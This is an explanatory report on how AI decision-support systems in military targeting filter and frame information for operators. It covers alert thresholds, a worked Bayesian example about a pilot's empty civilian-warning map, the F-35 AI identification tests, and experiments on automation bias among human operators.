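# How AI decision-support systems in military targeting shape what operators see and decide

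## What a targeting decision-support system does before a person decides

Military targeting is the work of choosing what to attack, in what order and by what means. Armed forces have used computers for parts of this work for decades. Air-defence crews use software to detect objects in the sky, and a simple program can use an aircraft's fuel and speed to calculate how far it will fly. Such decision-support systems gather information, analyse it or recommend a course of action, but leave the decision to a person. Many newer systems, including the US military's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, use machine learning. They rely on statistical patterns extracted from large amounts of data as well as rules written by programmers.

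"Operator" here means anyone who decides on or approves a strike with the system's help, whether a pilot, an analyst, a targeting officer or a commander. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) uses the standard name for the software but does not assume that it supports anyone, because in many instances it appears to diminish the human role. Much depends on what happens to the information before the operator sees it.

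### From sensor data to a strike

Targeting procedures differ between countries, and so does the meaning of "target". NATO's 2021 targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, defines the word so broadly that the United States entered a reservation. The US procedure is convenient to follow because much of it is public. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) lays out a cycle of six phases, which overlap in practice: the commander's objectives, the development and ranking of targets, the analysis of available weapons and other means, the commander's decision, the mission itself, and the assessment afterwards.

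In a hypothetical case, an enemy unit may be storing rockets in a warehouse at the edge of a town. The commander has already told the staff that rocket stores are a priority. A drone films lorries arriving at night, and a listening post picks up a radio call nearby. Intelligence analysts combine this with older reports on how the enemy supplies its rocket units and propose the building as a possible target. They open an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages that holds the intelligence on the building along with planning and legal notes, and file it under an identifying code. Many of the people who handle the case after that will know the warehouse from its database entry and will never watch the drone footage.

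Once the folder meets a set standard, the warehouse joins a list of candidates. If the commander sees a high risk that the analysts have mistaken the building's function, or that civilians use it too, the intelligence agencies can vet it. Vetting is optional because the agencies could not vet every target. Their answer does not bind the commander. A validation board or similar body then checks the candidate against the commander's guidance, the rules of engagement (the orders on when and how troops may use force) and the law of war. A military lawyer advises, and civil-military staff advise on civilians and protected sites. The command also keeps a no-strike list, a register of protected places such as hospitals and schools. If the warehouse had a clinic in its annexe, the clinic would belong on that list, but it would appear there only if somebody knew about it and had entered it.

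Whether that condition is met depends partly on staffing. The Department of War's *DoW 2025 CP CoE Annual Report* (2026), from its centre for the protection of civilians, records that staff and funding for reducing civilian harm were still reduced at the end of fiscal year 2025.

Three duties in the law of war apply to the decision. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians and civilian objects apart from fighters and military objectives, and to direct attacks only at the latter. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians. When the US Department of Defense announced an update to its Law of War Manual, it highlighted the duty to verify and affirmed that commanders may act fast on "good-faith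 assessments of the information available at the time". If software determines which information is available, its design affects what a good-faith assessment can take into account.

Suppose the warehouse passes validation. The commanders of the air, land and sea forces, among others, nominate validated targets for the coming period, and staff merge the nominations into one ranked list. The list may hold more targets than the forces can strike, so the staff draw a cut line where they expect resources to run out. Specialists match weapons to the warehouse. Trained staff produce a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the civilian harm the strike would cause. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out basing the decision on that estimate alone.

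Targeting staff then condense the folder into a target brief, and planners and intelligence officers present the whole plan to the commander, usually as a summary. The commander approves the list, with or without changes, or rejects it. Orders go out, and an aircrew plans the flight. Before anyone releases a weapon, the crew or the controllers must confirm that the object in front of them is what the folder describes. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage.

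Staff take a target that turns up unexpectedly through a shorter process of six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), usually within the current day's operations. The general standards of diligence stay the same, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff may know less about such a target before they strike it. A single aircraft with both sensors and weapons can carry out nearly all the steps, with a much shorter approval process. Its crew has little time to consult a target folder, if one exists, and has to rely on the display.

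People filter information at each of these steps, with or without software. The analyst leaves things out of the folder, the targeting officer leaves more out of the brief, and the commander may hear a few sentences about the warehouse. A decision-support system can take over any of this work or speed it up. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) sort what such systems do into describing (flagging relevant items, for instance), predicting (where enemy troops will move) and recommending (which target, which weapon). They find current or near-future uses in every phase of targeting except setting overall objectives, where they judge AI support to be more of an aspiration so far.

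### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. It works only while forces carry out the mission, whereas decision support can be used long before. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks unless something prevents it, but Blanchard and Bruun point out that the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only when a person accepts the output and acts on it.

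This can be a strong safeguard, depending on whether the operator has the time, the authority and, above all, the evidence to reject a wrong output.

The boundary can also shift within one piece of equipment. The US Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target the system has detected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. The mode depends on a setting and the orders that govern it. Habit can have a similar effect without a change of setting. If operators approve whatever the software recommends, because recommendations arrive quickly and have usually been right, then by Blanchard and Bruun's account the military is in effect using its decision-support system as an autonomous weapon, with a person nominally in charge.

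### Four stages of automation

A finer distinction than "human or machine" comes from research on cockpits and control rooms. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work that a machine can take over into four stages:

1. acquiring information;
2. analysing it;
3. selecting a decision;
4. carrying the decision out.

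Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. In the warehouse example, the first stage is pointing the drone's camera and bringing its film into the system. In the second, software combines the film with the radio call and estimates that the building holds rockets. The third produces a recommendation to strike, perhaps with a particular bomb. The fourth is releasing and guiding the bomb.

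A machine may automate the first stage by highlighting some items and leaving the rest visible, or by filtering, so that the operator sees only the selected items. An operator who distrusts a highlight can check the other items on the same screen, but can't do this when the system has filtered them out.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment that compared three ways of dividing the stages between pilot and computer: manual control, full automation, and a partial version in which the computer located and identified the target while the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring measure under partial than under full automation, and the researchers took their results to support leaving weapon release, the fourth stage, with the pilot. However, response times and tracking errors do not measure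 whether a pilot would have noticed that the computer had identified the wrong target.

Policy on "human control" has a similar emphasis. Nadibaidze and colleagues observe that the global debate, including the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, has long concentrated on "the tail end of the targeting process", the weapon itself. The usual definition of an autonomous weapon, one that can "select" targets and "apply force" to them, covers the third and fourth stages. A military could therefore comply with a rule that a person must approve every strike and still fully automate the first two stages, where filtering happens. The International Committee of the Red Cross and several research institutes now write about decision support as well, but a promise to keep a human "in the loop" still gives little information about what that human will see.

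### Where a system selects and frames

Filtering is the system's selection of which information reaches the operator. Framing is the wording, order, symbols and defaults used to present that information. At least six points involve filtering or framing, and the warehouse example can illustrate them all.

The choice of sources comes first, because the software can display only information from the sources it is connected to. Suppose it draws on drone video and intercepted radio, while an aid organisation's list of clinics is in a file on a liaison officer's computer. The map then shows no clinics, and the operator cannot tell from the screen whether a search found none or no search was done.

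The system then applies an alert threshold, the estimated probability above which it shows a warning. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and image-recognition software gives each of three outbuildings a 0.4 probability of having people living in it, the system shows no warning. Yet if the estimates are sound and independent of one another, the chance that at least one outbuilding has people living in it is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 per cent. A threshold below 0.4 would flag all three, but across a whole town it would also produce many false alarms, and operators who see too many of those may stop reading the warnings.

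Ranking hides some information even though all of it remains available. The folder on the warehouse may contain forty observations, which the software sorts by their relevance to rockets. A sighting of children in the yard has no bearing on rockets, so it lands near the bottom, and an officer with three minutes reads only the top ten. Ranking between targets also determines which folders anyone opens.

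A summary can lose the detail that would have changed the decision. An analyst might note that two families entered the annexe on three of five mornings, and that nobody has seen them since Tuesday, when cloud closed in. The summary might then read "possible intermittent civilian presence, none observed since Tuesday". Each word is defensible, but the summary omits how many people there were, what time of day they came and the cloud. The commander may assume the families have left, when cloud was blocking the camera's view.

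Operators take in symbols faster than words. A display might mark the suspected rocket store with a large red diamond and the families with a small grey dot that disappears when the operator zooms out. The diamond also cues the operator to look at the store, which takes their attention away from the annexe.

Finally, the system sets a default option, which takes effect if the operator changes nothing. The planning screen may open with a bomb already selected and the "approve" button active, while requesting another hour of surveillance requires going through four menus and writing a reason. The operator can still choose either, but under time pressure the extra effort may be enough to discourage the request.

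This can happen without a malfunction. Blanchard and Bruun note that the risk may come from a design choice, since these systems exist to give a reduced picture of the battlefield. That reduction is useful because sensors produce more material than analysts can examine. An officer with a hundred hours of unsorted film could miss the families just as surely, so the risk of missing civilians is not enough reason to reject all filtering. It is more useful to ask which signs of civilians a particular system tends to drop, and whether the operator can find out that it has dropped something.

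### Four kinds of error

Automation bias means relying on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the two forms it usually takes. In an omission error, a person fails to notice or act on something because the system did not flag it. For example, the officer has film of the families but does not play it because the map shows no warning. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong output although other evidence contradicts it. For example, the officer watches the film and sees washing on a line, but approves the strike because the software rates the building as a rocket store with 95 per cent confidence.

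Commission errors can persist for years, even in an organisation with no enemy and no deadline. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. Despite substantial evidence of faults in the software, those in charge preferred to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting an algorithm's advice when the advice is right or when the algorithm is more reliable than the alternative. An officer who has received many false warnings about civilians from the software may dismiss a true one. Kahn and colleagues discuss a related bias against automation in the US Navy's handling of its Aegis combat system. Training that only teaches operators to distrust the machine could replace one error with the other.

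Kahn and colleagues trace automation bias to three sources: the user's experience and confidence, the system's technical design, and the organisation's rules and training. For filtering, technical design matters most because it determines whether the operator could have done better, which the term "bias" presupposes. If the operator could have opened the film of the families but didn't, that is an omission error, and training might help. But if the system never took in the film, the operator who approves the strike may be reasoning well from the evidence on the screen, and more vigilance would not reveal the families.

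## A worked example: a pilot who is not shown the civilians near an enemy unit

A pilot is flying towards an enemy mortar unit that has stopped beside some farm buildings. Software on the aircraft searches the sensor images for civilians and puts a yellow marker on the map wherever it finds them. The map shows the mortar unit but no yellow markers. The case and its numbers are fictional, but they make it possible to calculate how likely it is that civilians are there anyway.

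### What an empty map means

Suppose that civilians are close by at one in five of the places where such units stop in this district. The probability that civilians are present before any search, called the prior probability, is then 20 per cent. The software shows a marker in 80 per cent of cases where civilians are present (its hit rate) and in 10 per cent of cases where there are none (its false-alarm rate).

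Over 1,000 such flights, civilians are present on 200. The software finds them on 160 flights and misses them on 40. On the other 800 flights it raises 80 false alarms and leaves the map empty 720 times. The pilot therefore sees an empty map 760 times, and on 40 of those occasions there are civilians beside the unit. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same result in one line:

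P(civilians | no warning) = (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.04 / 0.76 ≈ 5.3%

The empty map lowers the estimated risk from one in five to one in nineteen, so a pilot would be wrong to ignore it.

Now suppose pilots complain about the false alarms and the developer makes the software stricter. It finds civilians in only 50 per cent of the cases where they are present, but its false-alarm rate drops to 2 per cent. Over 1,000 flights, false alarms fall from 80 to 16, while misses rise from 40 to 100. When the map is empty, there is now an 11.3 per cent chance that civilians are present. The sensor may also never have covered the farm, because of cloud or because the aircraft came in from the other side. In that case the empty map is no evidence, and the chance is still 20 per cent.

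The pilot may also be wrong about the software. A pilot who mistakenly believes that the original version has a hit rate of 99 per cent will reason soundly from that figure to a risk of about 0.3 per cent, when the true risk is 5.3 per cent.

| Reason for the empty map | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original software found nothing | 80% | 10% | 5.3% |
| Stricter software found nothing | 50% | 2% | 11.3% |
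| Sensor never covered the area | – | – | 20% |
| Original software, as the mistaken pilot understands it | 99% | 10% | 0.3% |

The map looks the same in all four rows.

Even a correct hit rate can mislead, because it is an average. If most of the developer's test images showed people in the open, the software might find 95 per cent of those people but only 30 per cent of people under a roof. On a farm at night most people are under a roof, and at that lower hit rate an empty map leaves a 16 per cent chance that civilians are there. A second pass might not help much, because a roof that hid the family on the first pass will hide them on the second as well. A second empty map would lower the original 5.3 per cent chance to about 1.2 per cent only if the two searches were independent.

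The risk also depends on how likely civilians were to be there before the pilot checked the map. If the unit had stopped next to a village market, where that likelihood might be 50 per cent, the original software's empty map would still leave a risk of 18 per cent.

### The alert threshold

Making the software stricter means raising its alert threshold, so that it warns only at higher probabilities. To choose a threshold, a designer has to compare two kinds of error. Let p be the probability of civilians. Showing no warning has an expected cost of p × C(miss), where C(miss) is the cost of failing to warn about civilians who are there. Showing a warning has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm). The system should warn when the first of these is larger, which works out as:

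p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

Elkan (2001) derives the general version of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, which also allows for correct outputs that have a cost. The costs need not be in money. Under this rule, it can be right to act on the less likely possibility, which surprises many people. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate.

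A designer who considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm would set the threshold at 1/51, or about 2 per cent. One who considers it 4 times as bad would set it at 1/5, or 20 per cent. If the software estimates a 10 per cent probability that there are civilians in the farmhouse, the first designer's system warns the pilot and the second's does not, although both have the same sensor, image and estimate. The difference comes from a value judgement about civilian lives and wasted time, which the pilot cannot see on the map.

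A designer who never thinks about these costs still makes a judgement about them by accepting a default threshold. Elkan notes that standard learning algorithms, which aim for the highest accuracy, implicitly use a threshold of 0.5. By the formula, that threshold is right only if a miss is exactly as bad as a false alarm. The warehouse software used this threshold, so it did not flag the three outbuildings at 0.4 each.

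Someone who really accepted the 50-to-1 weighting would want a warning on the map even after the original version of the software had searched the farm and found nothing, because the remaining risk of 5.3 per cent is above the 2 per cent threshold. With the false-alarm rate at 10 per cent, the hit rate would have to reach about 93 per cent before finding nothing would bring the risk below the threshold.

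The same rule appears in civilian uses. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies it to donor kidneys, where software decides whether an organ stays in the normal order of offers. The researchers tested relative costs from 0.1 to 9, which lowers the threshold from 91 per cent to 10 per cent without changing the underlying estimates. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026), a study of failing bridges, attributes the absence of an immediate warning mainly to the severity of the damage and the cost model. An engineer who took the lack of a warning as a reading of the bridge's condition alone would overlook the effect of the cost model.

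A single threshold is also a problem because some misses are worse than others. In Elkan's banking example, the cost of approving a fraudulent payment is the amount of the payment, so it varies from case to case. Similarly, missing a shelter with a hundred people in it is worse than missing two farm workers. Suppose the ratio of 50 to 1 was meant for a group of ten, so that each person counts for 5. The threshold would then be 9 per cent for two people and 0.2 per cent for a hundred. By its designer's own standards, a system that applies 2 per cent everywhere warns too readily about the farm workers and not readily enough about the shelter.

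A commander could set the ratio instead of the designer, and there is good reason to prefer this, since commanders answer for the strike. But this works only if the software lets the commander see and change the ratio, and the commander has thought about what it means.

### Different words for the same estimate

Suppose the designer has settled on a threshold and now has to choose the text for a map without markers. "No civilians detected" is true both of a farm that the sensor never covered, where the risk is 20 per cent, and of one that the software searched, where it is 5.3 per cent. If the map instead read "Area not searched" for the first farm, the pilot would know which risk applies and that the obvious next step is to search the area. This change requires the software to record where the sensor has looked, but it doesn't require a better sensor.

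The designer also has to choose how to express a risk that the map does show. Suppose 30 people live on the farm, with a 10 per cent chance that they are all at home and a 90 per cent chance that they are all away. From this estimate, the map could show either "civilians: 10 per cent" or "expected civilians: 3". The percentage may well reassure a pilot, since the farm is probably empty, while the same pilot may read "3" as three people who will be killed. The percentage also leaves out how many people are at risk, and "3" could equally describe three people who are certainly there. "10 per cent chance of about 30 people" includes both the probability and the number of people but takes longer to read.

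Work on computer security comes close to this problem. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, simulated analysts who decide which warnings of network attacks to pursue. With a missed attack weighted at 10 times a false alarm, the formula gives a threshold of 9.1 per cent. In one condition the display recommended action above that threshold; in another it showed raw confidence scores, and the simulated analysts acted only above 70 per cent. Far more attacks got through in the second condition, although the detection models were the same. No real analysts took part, and most of the result follows from the 70 per cent figure, which was an assumption about how cautious people behave. The simulation gives an idea of how much harm a badly matched display could do if people read it that way.

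### The case for showing the pilot less

A pilot with all the raw video could still miss the family at the farm, as could the officer with a hundred hours of unsorted film. Merel Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, drew on interviews and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners. She reports that one person would have needed 24 years to watch the drone footage from 2008, and that the US military could process only 10 to 15 per cent of its data. At least three technicians were needed to monitor and report on a single drone's video feed. A pilot flying alone has less time to watch video than any of them because he or she must also control the aircraft.

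A lower threshold means more false alarms, and even a small false-alarm rate can produce too many to tolerate because the software makes so many checks. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) gives figures for a system that warns drivers of hazards they cannot see. When the researchers allowed false alarms in 1 per cent of the short time windows that the system checks, it produced 58 false alarms per hour, or about one a minute. At 5 per cent, it produced 262 per hour. These hourly rates are rough because they come from only about six minutes of hazard-free recordings, but a driver would stop paying attention to the warnings even if the true rates were somewhat lower.

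This problem is worse when the danger is rare. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large organisation where only about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts related to real attacks. The pilot's software could have the same problem if it scanned every building on a long patrol instead of one farm next to a known target. If it checked 1,000 places and civilians were at risk in 10 of them, it would give 8 correct warnings and 99 false ones at the original setting, compared with 5 correct warnings and about 20 false ones at the stricter setting.

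Which setting protects more people then depends on how many warnings pilots check. If they check every warning from the stricter version, they find civilians in 5 of the 10 places. To do better with the original version, they have to check more than five-eighths of its warnings, and they may not after a few dozen false alarms. So a designer who hides weak signals from pilots isn't necessarily careless about civilians. But this argument depends on how pilots respond to false alarms, which the designer would need to measure, and it doesn't justify hiding that the sensor never covered an area.

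### What pilots see in practice

The pilot in the example has a screen on which civilians could in principle appear, but many real pilots lack even that. *Autonomous weapons* (2018), Ekelhof's essay for the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, follows a typical mission. An F-16 carries GPS-guided bombs to a military compound on a night of heavy rain and thick cloud. Before take-off, the pilot receives a package containing a description of the target, its coordinates, the recommended weapons, the exact aim point, the weather forecast and a collateral damage estimate. The estimate rates the risk to civilians as low if the pilot follows the measures already set for reducing it.

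The pilot then flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the compound. Because of the cloud, the pilot typically cannot see the target to confirm what it is. Because the collateral damage estimate is low, the command may have allowed the pilot to attack without calling in for approval. A computer suggests the best moment for release, the pilot presses the switch, and the bomb steers itself to the coordinates by satellite. Staff at headquarters, not the pilot, gathered the intelligence on the target and carried out the legal analysis earlier, and the pilot has to trust that they did both well.

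If a family had moved into a building next to this compound on the afternoon before the attack, the pilot would have to interpret the word "low" in the package rather than an empty map. The questions from the worked example would still apply: how good the search behind that word was, whether it covered the neighbouring buildings, and how old it is. But the intelligence and planning staff are the ones who can answer them, and the pilot usually sees only their conclusion.

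Pilots who receive a target from headquarters during a flight may know even less. Ekelhof writes that controllers brief them in the air and give them only the information needed for an effective attack, so a pilot may not know what type of target it is or why it is being attacked. A crew can also take off without material it should have had. For example, the American aircrew that attacked a hospital in Kunduz in 2015 left without the no-strike list.

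People disagree on whether the F-16 pilot has meaningful control. Article 36, a non-governmental organisation that campaigns on weapons, holds that pressing a "fire" button when a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not count as human control. But if the briefing was good enough, the pilot can arguably anticipate a particular weapon's effect on a known target. A writer in Just Security similarly argues that fighter pilots who shoot at aircraft too far away to see have meaningful control, even though they may have only seconds to decide and rely entirely on information from sensors. The two sides differ on how far second-hand information can replace seeing for oneself. Where pilots rely on such information, the safety of civilians on the ground depends largely on whether it includes them.

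Ekelhof thinks the debate wrongly focuses on the pilot, who is only one of many people with control over targeting. Others set objectives, develop targets, estimate harm and plan the attack. She considers software that selects data for analysts potentially even more influential than software that releases weapons, because earlier decisions limit what people later in the process can do. If a program at headquarters drops the footage of the family, the analyst leaves them out of the folder, the estimate comes out low, and the pilot gets permission to attack without asking. She also expects that such software could strengthen people's control by improving their understanding of the battlefield, if armed forces introduce it with care. How much responsibility remains with the pilot is a separate question.

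### AI identification in the cockpit

On 23 February, Lockheed Martin (2026) announced that it had test-flown an F-35 fighter with an AI model that helps identify what the aircraft's sensors detect. The F-35 already merges data from several sensors into a single picture. According to the company, the test, called Project Overwatch, was the first in which a tactical AI model produced its own identification in flight and put it on the pilot's display. The stated aim is to make identification faster, because pilots in combat have no time to piece the data together themselves. The Jerusalem Post reported that, for now, the pilot will still review the result and make the final decision.

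The model sorted out ambiguities among "emitters". In a military context, this word typically refers to sources of radio signals, such as radars and communications equipment, rather than to what a camera or an infrared sensor picks up (Breaking Defense, 2026). Breaking Defense also found that the company's release said little about how the AI works. If the model does rely on radio signals, it could help a pilot to tell an enemy air-defence radar from a friendly one, which could prevent some terrible mistakes. It would be of little use for finding a family in a farmhouse, because they have no radar. A pilot who sees a confident identification of the radar vehicle, with nothing next to it, would be wrong to conclude that the surroundings are clear, because the model has not searched them for civilians at all. This is the case shown in the 20 per cent row of the table.

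In August 2026 Lockheed Martin (2026) reported on another series of tests, with AI agents aboard the X-62, an experimental jet. The company said that pilots who delegate complex tasks to AI have more attention left for tactical information. The tests covered flying and interception, but the same reasoning applies to identification. Civilians could benefit if the information that the pilot then has time to look at includes signs of their presence.

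The February release gives no hit rate or false-alarm rate. The air force may have these figures, but without them outsiders cannot repeat the calculation from the beginning of this example for the F-35. According to the release, engineers used an automated tool after the flight to label new emitters, retrained the model within minutes and loaded the new version for the next flight. This helps if the enemy has switched on a radar that the old version did not recognise, but a pilot's sense of how reliable the model is may come from flights with an earlier version. In the example, a wrong belief about the hit rate was enough to make the pilot think a 5.3 per cent risk was 0.3 per cent.

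## Experiments on what operators miss when a system directs their attention

The case for hiding weak signals from a pilot depends on how people behave when an aid does part of the watching. Psychologists have studied this since the early 1990s, mostly in simulated cockpits and control rooms. The aids they tested were much simpler than a targeting system, which makes it easier to trace what people overlooked and why.

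### Events that the aid did not announce

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the fullest account. Eighty students each flew eight flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle on target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. These events occurred 100 times over the eight flights. For half the students, the computer announced the events and told them which button to press.

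The aid did not report six events that the map and gauges showed as usual, and six other times it gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted. The students knew that the aid could fail in both ways and that the other instruments were always right.

On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 per cent). A miss meant that the student did not react at all, since any button press, even a wrong one, counted as noticing. The aided students also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions, and nearly a quarter obeyed all six.

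Yet the aided students did better overall. The middle row of the table follows from the other two by subtraction.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which it was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, each student got about 11 more routine events right and about 6 more of the twelve wrong. If all errors count equally, the aid improved performance overall. But if an error on one of the twelve is more than about 1.8 times as serious as an error on a routine event, the students without the aid did better. In targeting, the difference in seriousness may be far larger. A system that finds nearly every vehicle but misses families inside buildings could raise an officer's overall score while making the worst errors more common.

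The students who used the aid relied on it even though they underrated it. It announced 94 per cent of events, but they thought the figure was about 81 per cent, so blind faith in the machine does not explain the result. The aid also did not free them for other work, since their tracking with the joystick was no better than the other group's and they found the session just as difficult. Lockheed Martin's claim that delegation leaves pilots more attention for tactical information may be true of its own system, but the claim needs a test of this kind.

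Skitka ran a further experiment on whether a second person acts as a safeguard, with 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. Both members of a pair had to watch the instruments, and the co-pilot also solved multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Some participants were told only that they could check the aid's instructions, others were told that they must, and a third group was told about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

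None of this had a detectable effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Explaining the two kinds of error did reduce commission errors, from 3.84 with the ordinary training to 2.59. This may be because an instruction from the aid gives a trained person something to check, and the word "Verify" can appear next to it. When the aid is silent, nothing on the screen prompts a check.

### A cue beside something more important

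A system that correctly directs people's attention to one object can also make them miss another. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) tested this in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* with eight civilians and eight people from the US Army and National Guard. Each sat in a small room with hilly terrain projected on the walls and wore glasses that simulated a helmet display. Acting as scouts, they searched for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines. An arrow pointed towards every tank and half the mines, but never towards soldiers. It changed into a frame when the object came into view.

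One trial in ten also included a nuclear device, which was always within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier but which the arrow never pointed to. The researchers told participants that reporting the device took priority over everything else. They also made it contrast more strongly with the background than the other objects did.

Participants found mines marked with arrows much faster than unmarked ones, and they found nearly all the tanks and soldiers. They reported the nuclear device in 72 per cent of trials when it was near an unmarked soldier, but in only 53 per cent when it was near a marked tank. The cue was always correct, so making it more accurate could not have closed the gap.

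Yeh and colleagues attribute the difference to the cue drawing attention to the tank and away from the rest of the scene. But all the tanks had arrows and none of the soldiers did, so tanks themselves may have drawn some of the attention. Each trial also ended as soon as the participant reported one object, so someone whom the arrow led straight to a tank could finish without searching further. Finding a soldier took longer, which gave participants more opportunity to come across the device. Participants who reported the device near a tank did so slightly faster, on average, than they reported tanks, which would fit with them either noticing it early or stopping their search.

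When the officer in the warehouse example looks at the rocket store, the red diamond may narrow the officer's view or end the search. Either way, nobody looks at the annexe. Which explanation is right matters more to a designer, because making the officer search for longer would help if the diamond ends the search, but perhaps not if it narrows the officer's view.

Participants also missed the device in 28 per cent of the trials without a cue. The device was rare, and people are worse at finding what they do not expect, even when they know it is important. So removing the red diamond would not be enough to make officers notice civilians, especially if they seldom see any in the places they review.

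Yeh's dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), again found that cues helped people detect expected targets but drew attention away from unexpected ones. The size of the effect depended on how reliable the cue was. Yeh and Wickens's 2001 article was based on this dissertation. Later experiments with desktop screens, augmented-reality headsets and virtual reality confirmed that cues speed up search, but showed only a trend towards missing the uncued, more important object. The benefit of cueing is therefore better established than the size of this cost.

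### Information aids and decision aids

The aid in the NASA experiment both reported events and told people what to do. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) separated these functions in a simulated command post, where eighteen participants decided which targets to engage. One aid organised the information participants needed. Three others also recommended engagements, to varying degrees. Participants used the aids at two levels of reliability.

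When the aids were right, people decided faster than they did by hand. When an aid at the higher level of reliability was wrong, people given a recommendation lost more accuracy than people given only organised information. At the lower level, both types of aid did harm when they failed. The researchers concluded that designers who cannot guarantee a fully reliable recommendation should give people information, or tools for inspecting the raw data.

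*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey. According to this summary, automation bias tends to be stronger when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports analysis. It also tends to be stronger when users get no indication of the aid's confidence in each case.

People are better able to catch errors in an information aid than in a recommendation only if they can still see the information the aid worked from, and filtering hides it. So even if a military avoids automated recommendations, automating the gathering and analysis of information can still make errors harder to catch.

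Automation bias has also been studied outside the cockpit, in a task where the computer helps decide where a weapon goes. Controllers can redirect the Tactical Tomahawk cruise missile during flight, for example when a more urgent target appears. They have to choose a missile that can reach the new target and consider what will happen to that missile's original target. Mary Cummings (2004) and a colleague broke this task into steps, from noticing a change to acting on it, to establish which steps a computer should take over. They then tested a simple prototype of a decision aid. It showed a potential for automation bias, and more automation did not necessarily improve controllers' performance. Because the prototype was only a rough version of the planned interface, the test cannot give an error rate for real missile crews.

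### How the information gets lost

Operators can miss evidence for several reasons, and counting only missed events does not always show which one applied. The nuclear device is the clearest example of one of these reasons. The operator is looking at the scene, but the cue determines which part they look at and perhaps when they stop. This can happen even if they have no particular trust in the system, because it is sensible to start looking where an arrow points.

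In reduced checking, the person leaves a source of evidence unread. Jovchevski and colleagues call it "weak" automation bias when someone follows a cue, or the absence of one, without consulting accessible evidence to the contrary. In "strong" automation bias, the person is aware of that evidence and follows the system anyway. Experiments have also found an intermediate case, in which people look at the contradicting information without taking it in. A log of which windows an officer opened could not be used to tell this case from a proper check.

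Researchers disagree on whether people check less because they use an aid as a shortcut to save mental effort or because they trust it more than it deserves. The first explanation better fits the students who underrated their aid and still missed what it missed. But students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that Skitka and her colleagues compared this to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone, with the computer as a member of the group.

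Why people follow a wrong recommendation may depend on how hard the evidence is to reach. Jovchevski and colleagues describe earlier and later work by Skitka's group on the belief that computers make better decisions. This belief strongly predicted whether people followed a wrong recommendation when all the relevant data were easily accessible, but vigilance and effort mattered more when the data were harder to obtain. Checking on a family in an annexe may mean finding and watching an hour of film, so an officer's opinion of the software may matter less than the work required to check.

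People who know that an aid usually announces problems may also take its silence to mean that there are none, as the pilot did with the empty map. They are often right. In the NASA experiment, unannounced events came about once every eleven minutes on average, so a student who assumed at any given moment that all was well would nearly always have been correct. But this experience gives people little reason to check, and the rare unannounced event looks the same as the uneventful minutes before it.

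Wickens, Clegg and colleagues treat missing advice and wrong advice as separate problems in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. They studied both at the first failure after a long run of correct performance, when an operator has the least reason to expect one.

A study of air traffic controllers offers weak evidence that missed warnings harm performance more than false alarms, which would favour the lower alert threshold in the pilot example. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, gave controllers an aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft. Reliable automation helped them detect more conflicts, and detect them sooner, than they could manually, while imperfect automation made their performance significantly worse. They did slightly worse with an aid prone to misses than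 with one prone to false alarms, but this was only a marginal trend.

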